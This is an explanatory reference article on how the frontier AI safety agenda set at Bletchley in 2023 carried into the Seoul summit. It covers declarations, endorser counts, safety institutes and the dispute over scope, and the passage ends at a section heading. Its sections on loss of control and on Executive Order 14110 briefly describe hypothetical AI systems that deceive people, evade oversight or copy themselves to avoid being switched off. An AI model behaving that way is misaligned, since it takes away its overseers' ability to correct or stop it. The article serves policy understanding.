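# How the frontier AI safety agenda set at Bletchley shifted at later summits

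## The AI summits and what setting an agenda means

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the benefits and dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and devoted it to the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Seoul hosted the next in 2024, followed by Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The 2023 meeting was called a "Safety" summit, the Paris meeting an "Action" summit and the New Delhi meeting an "Impact" summit. Britain had tried to set the subject of a new field of diplomacy before anyone else did, and the later names raise the question of how far it succeeded.

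### A series with no charter

No treaty founded the AI summit series, and it has no permanent secretariat to keep records and track what governments promised. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, points out that the series reversed the usual order by starting with meetings. Governments normally agree a treaty first, which creates an organisation whose secretariat then convenes the meetings, as with the annual UN climate conferences. The memo draws on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, and its contributors include Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley. This makes it a well-informed source on how the summits are run, but a less detached one when it calls the first two a success.

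The summits have no rulebook, so the host makes most decisions, starting with the guest list. Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, reported that only six of the EU's 27 member states had an invitation by 7 September 2023. Half of the 40 companies and industry groups on the final list had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Ministers from all the invited governments met on the first day. On the second, a smaller group of leaders met and agreed a separate statement on safety testing. The governments at the ministers' meeting were also the ones that endorsed the summit's declaration, so Britain had largely decided who would endorse it when it chose the guests.

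Later hosts used the same freedom differently. France added tracks on topics such as the future of work and culture, and expected more than 90 countries. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) note that India's summit in New Delhi was the first that people could attend without an invitation. They also report a complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science policy chief, that the summit's overlap with Chinese Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan kept some people away. Switzerland has chosen two priorities for the Geneva summit: AI as a driver of prosperity, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. NDTV (2026) reports that the Swiss will hold it back to back with AI for Good, the UN telecommunications agency's annual event. Velasco and colleagues conclude that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national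 priorities.

A summit's written outcome is a declaration, a joint text that governments endorse but that does not legally bind them. A government that endorses one and then ignores it risks, at most, some embarrassment. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classifies the Paris text as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument, and records that the member states finished voting on it on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

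### Who came and who endorsed

Endorsing a declaration requires no ratification, so a government can join after the summit ends. Any count of endorsers should therefore include the date it was made.

| Date | Official name | Host | Rough attendance | Endorsers, with date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | About 100 people | 28 countries and the EU (1 November 2023); 29 and the EU (23 October 2024) |
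| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 19 to 28 governments, depending on the source | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024). Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU (22 May 2024) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France, with India | Over 1,000 people | 58 countries (11 February 2025); 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (13 February 2025) |
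| 16–20 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | India | 600,000 recorded participants | 88 countries and organisations (21 February 2026); 91 (24 February 2026); 92 (31 May 2026) |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | Forthcoming | Forthcoming |
| 2028 | – | United Arab Emirates | Forthcoming | Forthcoming |

Some writers count 28 participants at Bletchley and others 29, depending on whether they include the UK as host. Velasco and colleagues count only the guests, which makes 27 countries and the EU. The UK government's press release (2023) includes the UK, which makes 28 countries and the EU. New Zealand appears in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees, but the government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows it joining only in October 2024.

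Seoul produced separate texts for leaders, who met by video, and for ministers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the endorsers of each. Accounts of attendance differ. Velasco and colleagues write that the same 28 participants came as at Bletchley, while the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reports that 19 countries were represented.

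On the closing day of the Paris summit, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries had signed the declaration. The French presidency was already telling reporters that more might sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Two days later, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 countries and two international bodies. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 signatories, which would fit one more signing later.

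The New Delhi list also grew. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers the day after the summit closed. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had then joined. The longest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. In the last row, the entry for the Emirates as host in 2028 comes from Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

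The attendance column doesn't measure influence. Britain capped Bletchley at a hundred people to keep the discussion small, while New Delhi's 600,000 is the recorded turnout at an event open to the public.

### Frontier AI, misuse risk and loss of control

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set the scope of Bletchley in advance, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A program that only reads chest X-rays falls outside this definition, however good it is, because it does one thing. Officials call this narrow AI, and they left room in the summit's scope for a few dangerous cases of it. Because the definition compares models with the most advanced ones of the day, a chatbot model that led the field in November 2023 was frontier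 AI then but no longer is, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Critics disliked a definition that shifts as models improve. Four AI companies had launched an industry body in July 2023 whose own definition covered only models that *exceed* the best existing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called the frontier model "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models outside regulation. The British definition partly answers his objection, because the words "match or" bring in the best current models, but it doesn't address concerns about older or weaker systems already in use.

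Misuse risk is the danger that people use an AI system to do serious harm. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit as the Prime Minister's representative, gave the example of attackers using a model to make existing threats such as cyber-attacks worse. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* listed three kinds of misuse risk: science with both peaceful and military uses, cyber-attacks, and disinformation.

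Loss of control is the danger that an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. This could happen without anyone intending harm. The same discussion paper described two ways it could come about. In the first, people gradually hand decisions to systems whose aims differ from their own, perhaps because the systems are convenient and usually right. In the second, a system itself works to reduce human control, for example by copying itself to another computer to avoid being switched off. The ministers at Seoul had a similar danger in mind when they listed deception and "autonomous replication" among the ways a model might evade human oversight.

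### Framing, agenda-setting and the first mover

Framing means choosing which features of an issue count as the problem, and so which remedies look relevant. The British scope paper framed the Bletchley summit around misuse and loss of control. It named misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation as real concerns that other international processes and national governments could handle better. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model to sift job applications. There are at least two accurate ways to describe the problem. If it is discrimination, the natural remedies are audits and equality law, and the people to consult are employment lawyers and the applicants. If it is what a bioweapons programme could do with the same model, the remedy is a laboratory test before release, and the people to consult are security officials and the model's developers. *UK AI Summit Debrief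 Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the British with a precise scope and observes that the summit moved long-term risks to the forefront of the safety discussion.

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues governments discuss, before they take any decision. Britain could not make the United States or China regulate any company, but it could arrange for ministers from both to spend 1 November 2023 discussing frontier AI instead of, say, jobs or copyright. A government might also get leaders to meet about AI but fail to determine which AI issues they discuss, so that they talk about investment, for example.

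The first mover is the government that first defines an issue and convenes others around its definition. Britain did this for frontier AI at summit level, and its leaders were open about what they hoped to gain. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Afterwards, a government statement to the UK Parliament claimed that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". The government was praising its own summit soon after it ended, but the claim is good evidence of its aim.

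### What a government may gain by defining an issue first

Diplomats drafting a new declaration tend to start from the last one, because everybody has already accepted its wording and reopening it would mean another argument. The leaders at Seoul described their text as building on the work at Bletchley, and the ministers there used the term "frontier AI" throughout the safety part of theirs. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) says that even the Paris statement, which differs a good deal in subject, "builds on" both earlier declarations.

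A definition can spread further through institutions than through words alone. In September 2023 the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, which put the chosen subject in the name of a body with staff and money. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU backed the creation of safety institutes and declared an ambition to link them, with joint work on test methods and data sets. A country that already runs such an institute has methods to offer, and newcomers may find it easier to adopt them than to develop their own.

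Scientists working under Bengio were asked to gather the evidence on the risks of advanced AI for what is now the International AI Safety Report, and ministers at Seoul welcomed the prospect of a final version before the Paris summit. Ministers who rely on such a report get evidence organized around the topics chosen by those who commissioned it. Velasco and colleagues add that the first hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety that later hosts might lack. A host without that expertise can draw on outside experts or choose another subject.

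The second possibility may make the advantage smaller than it looks. A government that wants to change the agreed subject in a treaty body must win over the others, whereas in the summit series it only has to host. A narrow first definition also leaves some governments feeling excluded, and a country mainly worried about jobs or access to computing power has good reason to propose a different problem when it hosts. Evidence is needed to tell how these forces balanced out, and the answer depends on what counts as a sign that an agenda has lasted.

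### Four checks of durability

The sections that follow use four checks. They are this reference's own yardstick; no summit or institution prescribes them.

The first check is whether a later declaration still names frontier AI, misuse and loss of control, and whether it treats them as its subject or as one item in a list. This check comes first because wording is the easiest thing to compare. But a government can repeat a phrase out of courtesy and mean little by it, so repeated wording alone would be weak evidence that the agenda survived.

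The bodies created are harder to fake because an institute has a budget, employees and a mandate, which may outlast the enthusiasm of the leaders who founded it. The important question is whether the testing institutes, their network and the scientific report still exist and still do the work governments set them up to do. A change of name may signal a change of mandate or may be mostly cosmetic.

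Duties accepted are promises to do something specific by a set time, such as a company's promise to publish the level of risk at which it would hold back a model. They are tested by whether anyone took on the duty and whether they then performed it. The priority that leaders give the subject is the least stable of the four measures and the most open to interpretation. It shows in who attends, what they choose to speak about, and which points they press even when an ally objects. The four are checked separately because an agenda could keep its institutes but lose leaders' attention, or the reverse.

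## How Britain and the United States made frontier risk the subject in 2023

### How "frontier" came to mean danger

For most of its short history, the phrase "frontier AI" meant AI at the cutting edge of research and did not imply danger. In *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept*, Nerlich (2023) searched news and academic databases and found the earliest clear uses in about 2018, several of them in Chinese sources. China's science minister, for example, spoke that year of training experts to work on "frontier AI-related science issues".

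The meaning of "frontier AI" that governments adopted dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) used the term for foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose "severe risks to public safety". Developers train foundation models on a broad mass of data, and others can then adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing personalised disinformation, mounting unprecedented cyber-attacks and escaping human control through deception. Anderljung and colleagues thought the models on the market in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have such capabilities, but the next generation might. Their definition included models that only might be dangerous because they wanted rules to apply before anyone had shown a particular model to be dangerous.

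Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulation because developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a new model will gain, and may miss some of them in testing. Even if a developer finds a dangerous ability, they argued, it has no dependable way to stop users from exploiting it. Once someone steals or openly releases a model, other people can run it without the safeguards. They concluded that companies would not regulate themselves well enough, and that governments needed safety standards, information about what the laboratories were building, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. They admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise to put into law. Of the 24 people listed on the paper, seven gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and most of the others worked at universities and research institutes.

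Companies were also using the word "frontier". On 26 July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced a new industry body called the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023).

By then it had also reached the White House. On 21 July, the Biden administration published voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the text of the commitments, limits promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The promise to test new models before release therefore did not cover any chatbot already available to the public that summer.

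The companies agreed to check whether their models could help with weapons, hack or copy themselves. They also agreed to look for bias and discrimination, develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and support research on privacy. The United States had thus used the frontier to decide which models to cover, without limiting which harms counted. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report, pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

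### What lead the two governments had

The United States had an advantage because nearly all the important companies were American, so it could legislate for them or summon their chief executives. Britain had Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company. Britain could not expect to control the industry through regulation at home, so it built its own team that could test the models, which it could do without passing a law.

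The government had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, and it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, an arrangement modelled on the body that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce's original purpose was broader than safety. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, describes the money as meant to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI". According to the same statement, ministers renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. Its tasks still included finding uses for AI in public services.

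The government's announcement explained the new name by describing frontier AI as models "which could have dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety". Nerlich noticed that the same words appear in a blog post that Anderljung and two co-authors had published in July. This is unusually direct evidence of how a phrase moved from a research group into a ministry in about two months.

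Hogarth's recruits fitted the new name. His first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), listed seven advisers. Three were senior national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and Christiano specialised in keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. The others were a doctor and Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the summit. The early partner organisations included ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves and survive without help, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. Another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, was to work on tests of social effects. The team probably knew more about weapons, hacking and loss of control than about harms such as unfair decisions on welfare benefits.

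Britain's lead over other governments lay in its expertise and its access to companies' models. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later he counted a collective fifty years. The second progress report, by Hogarth (2023), put the figure at 150 years on 30 October, with 11 partner organisations. These figures show that Britain could hire, but not whether the team had found anything out. Still, few governments could have matched them, and it would have been harder still to copy the deep access to models that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the team. Hogarth argued that without a government team, companies would be "marking their own homework". But the team's access depended on the companies' goodwill, because no British law obliged them to grant it.

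### How the summit papers narrowed the subject

On 4 September, ministers published five objectives for the summit, the first four of which concerned risk, safety measures or research in frontier AI. Two weeks later, a statement to Parliament defined the summit's subject as risks that the most powerful systems create or make significantly worse. Its one example was information that could undermine biosecurity.

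The scope paper that followed, which the UK government last updated on 31 October, defined AI safety broadly as preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether to individuals or whole nations. It then narrowed the focus to misuse and loss of control, on the grounds that a small set of harms was most likely to appear at the frontier. For other harms, it pointed to bodies already working on them: the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which was drafting a code of conduct for developers. The summit was therefore left with the dangers that nobody else was handling.

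The definition of frontier AI had also changed. In September the government had borrowed the July definition, in which a model counts as frontier because it might be dangerous. The October definition dropped danger and compared models only with the best of the day. This made the category easier to apply, since anyone could see that ChatGPT was among the best systems, but few could agree on whether it threatened public safety. It also let governments that doubted the danger discuss the technology without conceding that it was dangerous.

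The UK government published a discussion paper on 25 October that supplied the technical reasoning. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, and its error falls in a regular way as they add data and computing power. These regularities, called scaling laws, make it likely that a larger model will be better in general, but researchers cannot use them to predict which particular skills it will gain. Users had repeatedly found abilities in released models that nobody had detected beforehand. Later additions, such as better prompts or access to a web browser, could also improve a model's abilities at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. If all this is right, a government cannot tell from a model's size whether it will help somebody make a pathogen, so it has to test the model, and one test before release may not be enough.

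The paper acknowledged that some experts considered some of the risks overstated. It described the AI agents of 2023, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, as struggling with most tasks and often getting stuck in loops. It also reported a continuing argument over whether language models reason or mostly memorise. But it stated that it concentrated on evidence *for* risks. That was a reasonable way to support its conclusion that more research was needed, but a minister who read nothing else would have seen a selective account.

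On 27 October, five days before the summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies. The same companies had made commitments at the White House in July, with Google in place of Google DeepMind.

### The American version

Two days before ministers met at Bletchley, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions that it assigned to over 50 federal bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles. Safety and security come first, and the others include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Britain had separated these other subjects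 from frontier risk, but the order covered them all in one document.

But one part of the order closely matched the British concern, under another name. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples are lowering the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". These are three of the four dangers in Anderljung and colleagues, and the one about evading human control appears in almost identical words. The definition omits only disinformation. The resemblance suggests that the people drafting policy in Washington and London were reading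 the same things, though it doesn't prove that officials copied the paper.

The order also went further than Britain by imposing duties on companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's obligations in national defence, to make them report their training plans for such models, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws). Until officials set better criteria, reporting applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ calculations per second had to report those too. A cluster at that threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the general training threshold in about eleven and a half days. The duties depended on presidential authority,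 and by January 2025 the Federal Register (2025) described the order as revoked.

On the afternoon of 1 November, while ministers were meeting at Bletchley, Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyber-attacks and biological weapons were profound threats that demanded global action. She asked whether it was not also "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because facial recognition had misidentified him. She argued that defining AI safety required governments to address the "full spectrum" of risk, and that American domestic policies should serve as a model for global policy.

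Harris's speech hardly contradicted the British scope paper, which had also begun with harms to individuals. She differed with the British over which risks should take priority and who should decide. She did not dispute that a two-day meeting needs a subject, but she objected to letting this one's subject settle what "AI safety" meant. She made that objection in London the day before she joined the summit. LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* (2023) reported the speech as a call to go beyond "existential" fears, so at least some of the British press understood her point.

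Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo kept much closer to the British wording in her speech at Bletchley. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) told the delegates that the most advanced systems posed dangers of their own, because people could misuse them and because they "may not operate as we intend", the same two categories Britain used. She welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute, the permanent successor to the taskforce, and announced that the United States would found its own inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The American institute would have a formal partnership with the British one.

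The two institutes shared a name but had different briefs. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the American institute would test for dangerous capabilities and also write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination and privacy. Britain could take the announcement as a compliment, because the most powerful government in the field had copied its institution within days of the launch. But the announcement also meant that American companies would have an American tester, so London could not become the only place where the world checked its most capable models.

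### What the Bletchley Declaration committed governments to

The declaration that ministers endorsed on 1 November is a little over two pages long and seems to have two purposes. The opening paragraphs of the UK government's published version cover the promise of AI for health, food security and the UN development goals, and then the risks of AI in daily life. Human rights, fairness, transparency, accountability, bias and privacy are among the issues it calls "critically important". Governments that cared about those issues could point to that sentence, but it led to no programme of work, and the declaration only welcomed what other forums were doing.

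The fourth paragraph defines frontier AI almost word for word as the October paper did, with the same allowance for dangerous narrow systems. It attributes the risks to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". "Unintended issues of control" is milder than "loss of control", and a diplomat could read it as covering anything from a chatbot that ignores instructions to a system nobody can switch off. The paragraph names cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern and adds disinformation, as something frontier systems may amplify. The scope paper had left misinformation to others, so the negotiators, or drafters anticipating them, had restored an excluded subject. China, the United States, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia all endorsed the strongest sentence, which acknowledges potential for "serious, even catastrophic,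 harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

In the next clauses, governments "resolve" to cooperate to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI and to act on them "as appropriate". They also recognise the value of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and accept that countries may classify risks differently according to national circumstances. Each of these qualifications protects a government from having to change its policy.

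The declaration devotes a paragraph to developers, saying that those building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing, evaluation and other measures. It also encourages all relevant actors to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. The responsibility is moral. No company endorsed the declaration, and it specifies no test that a model must pass. Still, this paragraph introduced into diplomacy the idea that the maker of a frontier model owes the public an account of how it will handle the danger.

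The declaration ends with two lines of work. One is to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks and keep it current as capabilities grow. The other is to develop national policies based on risk, including better tests and more expertise inside government. To help with both, the signatories promised to support an international network of research on frontier safety, and they agreed to meet again in 2024. On the second day of the summit, governments agreed to support the International AI Safety Report, which is the best-known product of the promise of shared science but does not appear in the declaration. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, compared the report to the work of the UN's climate panel.

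| Date in 2023 | Text | Which models | Misuse dangers named | Control danger named | Everyday harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | Foundation models that could threaten public safety | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, disinformation | Escaping human control by deception | Urgent, but for other rules |
| 21 July | White House commitments | More powerful than any yet released | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber-attacks | Self-replication | Included |
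| 30 October | Executive Order, in the Federal Register | "Dual-use" foundation models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks | Evading oversight by deception | Covered at length |
| 31 October (last update) | Scope paper of the UK government | Match or exceed today's best | Biological and cyber-attacks, interference with critical systems | Loss of control | For other forums |
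| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government | Match or exceed today's best | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | "Issues of control" | Important, but for other forums |

The texts are very similar in the fourth and fifth columns. Within four months, first two governments and then 28 had adopted, with small changes, a list of dangers from one white paper. The Americans and the British differed in the last column.

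The declaration contains no mechanism for enforcing its agenda. It sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, no duty to let outsiders test models, and no deadline except the next meeting. It also doesn't mention military AI or models that anyone may download and modify.

Some of these gaps were deliberate. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records "more ambitious policies" that participants raised and agreed to discuss again in Korea and France. Several wanted to give the voluntary commitments a legal basis eventually. One suggestion was to presume, in certain circumstances, that a model is dangerous until its maker proves otherwise, so that it must pass through "gates" before release. Other suggestions were to have governments test models early in training, to limit how often a system may fail or surprise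 its operators, and to require an infallible off-switch where AI runs critical infrastructure. Participants disagreed about openly released models, which can spread dangerous capabilities but also let independent researchers study safety. The summary shows that stronger measures were discussed at Bletchley, but it is the chair's own account and names no countries, so it does not show how much support any of them had.

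### The smaller group on the second day

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration. Ten countries and the EU backed the statement on testing from the leaders' session the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the ten as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain. Ten companies or company divisions were also party to the statement, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French firm Mistral. China and India were absent. No African or Latin American country took part, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile had endorsed the declaration.

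Sunak defended inviting China on the ground that a serious strategy had to engage all the leading AI powers. He said that some had opposed the invitation and others had predicted that Beijing would never agree to anything. The agreement he described on testing, however, was among "like-minded" governments and companies. This restriction made sense because testing whether a frontier model is useful in a cyber-attack involves knowing exactly how to use it for one, and Western governments were not going to share that knowledge with China. As a result, a broad group agreed that there was a problem, but a small group of mostly rich allies kept the practical work on it to itself.

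The small group's agreement was less definite than the speeches implied. The UK government's summary describes an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released", and Sunak called it a landmark. In the statement, governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place. They "plan", depending on their circumstances, to invest in the capacity to test, and they "will plan to" work towards shared methods and, in due course, standards. Each government would be responsible for the models developed in its own country, which left most of the work to the United States. Each would also share results with countries where a company deployed the model, if it could do so securely. The statement does not specify what happens when a model fails. According to the summary, the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of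 their next models, also with no stated penalty for backing out.

Even so, the statement gave the British institute a concrete first task: to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. Sunak also thanked the companies for agreeing to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their systems. This access was a favour to one government, and it was the most valuable thing Britain gained at Bletchley that a later host could not simply change.

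### The quarrel over the narrow scope

Opposition to the scope had begun well before the summit. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible AI, wrote in October that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda", and that the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary. Nerlich quotes both him and Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, who said there was no evidence of an existential threat. Sharkey argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracted from problems with systems already used in policing, job interviews and passport control, which research had shown to be inaccurate and prejudiced. Critics organised their own events around the summit, on workers' rights, borders, education, creativity and AI's harm to the climate.

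There are two separate complaints here. The first is that ministers have limited time, and time spent on a hypothetical pathogen is taken from real harms such as wrongful arrests. The strength of this complaint depends on how likely one thinks the pathogen is, and in 2023 the evidence was thin. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that existing models did not seem to have reached the danger level. But a government that waits for proof of a dangerous capability may get it from an attack. Legal tools such as discrimination law also already existed for the problems Sharkey cited, whereas almost nobody outside the companies could test a frontier model. That is a good reason to build a testing team, but a weaker reason to make frontier risk the only subject of a world summit.

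The other complaint is that the focus on future models served the companies building them. It draws attention away from the products a company is selling now, and the July commitments show how this can happen. It also makes governments depend on the company for advice, because only the company has the model. If governments required licences, a large company could bear the cost more easily than a start-up. The record supports part of this complaint. Company staff helped to write the July paper that tied the term to danger, and the companies sat with heads of government on the second day of the summit.

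The evidence is weaker for Stilgoe's stronger claim that the industry set the agenda. He believed that OpenAI had coined the term, but Nerlich found uses from years earlier. The government took its wording from a blog post by three people who had listed no company affiliation on the July paper. That paper called for governments to regulate some of its authors' employers and argued that self-regulation would not be enough. Hogarth wanted a neutral party to develop the tests instead of the companies. Several of his advisers came from national security, which may also explain the choice of subject, since biological weapons and cyber-attacks were already part of those officials' work. Companies were probably comfortable with the focus on frontier risk, and some of their staff had helped to develop it, but people in government supported it willingly for their own reasons.

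The organisers answered, as they had in the scope paper, that other harms mattered and other forums were dealing with them. The Council of Europe was indeed negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7 had just finished its code of conduct. But Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which came to Bletchley, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe, so they had no vote in three of the four forums to which the organisers had referred their other concerns.

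Participants at Bletchley also raised concerns beyond frontier risk. The chair's summary reports "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised" and a call to tackle present harms with the same energy as those at the frontier. Participants discussed elections, inequality, biased data, and developing countries that would feel the effects of AI without having the means to build it. Some considered access to data and computing power among the most critical needs. Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. The declaration welcomed "development-orientated approaches", but its agenda for further work dealt only with frontier risk.

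## How the Seoul summit of 2024 added company commitments and widened the agenda

Britain co-hosted the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, so it had a say in how its agenda changed. At Bletchley, AI companies had agreed to support outside testing of their next models. In Seoul, 16 companies promised in writing to set limits on risk and not to develop or release a model that they could not keep within those limits. The governments in Seoul also made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety, a much broader agenda than Britain had set at Bletchley.

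### Three goals instead of one

Rishi Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day. According to the UK government press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the leaders were to discuss innovation and inclusivity as well as the commitments made at Bletchley. The ministers' programme for the second day covered safety, sustainability and resilience.

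Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' text, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In it, the leaders call safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". This phrase changes how governments can argue about a policy. At Bletchley, the main question about a rule that delayed a risky model was whether it reduced the risk. After Seoul, a government could also cite an agreed text to object that the rule held back start-ups or kept the technology from poorer countries.

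The leaders mention frontier AI in only one sentence, where they recognise the "particular responsibility" of its developers and "note" the companies' promises. They don't mention misuse, loss of control or Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. Their support for safety institutes and a network linking them is more concrete.

The Asia Business Daily reported that Yoon said in his closing remarks that the declaration raised Bletchley's ministerial agreement to the level of heads of government. The people endorsing it did hold higher rank, but the number of countries fell from 28 to ten, the same allies that had backed the testing statement on Bletchley's second day.

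The ministers' text keeps much more of the British agenda. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The ministers begin with the need to guard against the "full spectrum" of AI risks, the phrase Kamala Harris had used in London when she objected to Bletchley's narrow focus. Under innovation, they support access to AI resources for small firms and the use of low-power chips, a subject that suited South Korea, which has a large chip industry. Under inclusivity, they favour AI education, linguistic diversity and a bigger role for developing countries.

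Bletchley's critics had wanted the agenda widened to cover harms that people were already suffering. The ministers' safety principles at Seoul do include privacy and accountability, but most of what the summit added concerned the benefits of AI and who would share in them. Velasco and colleagues treat Seoul as a precedent for a summit that keeps advanced AI at its centre and adds the opportunities it offers. That describes the ministers' statement well, but it fits the leaders' declaration less well, because frontier AI is hardly central to it.

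### The plan to define severe risk
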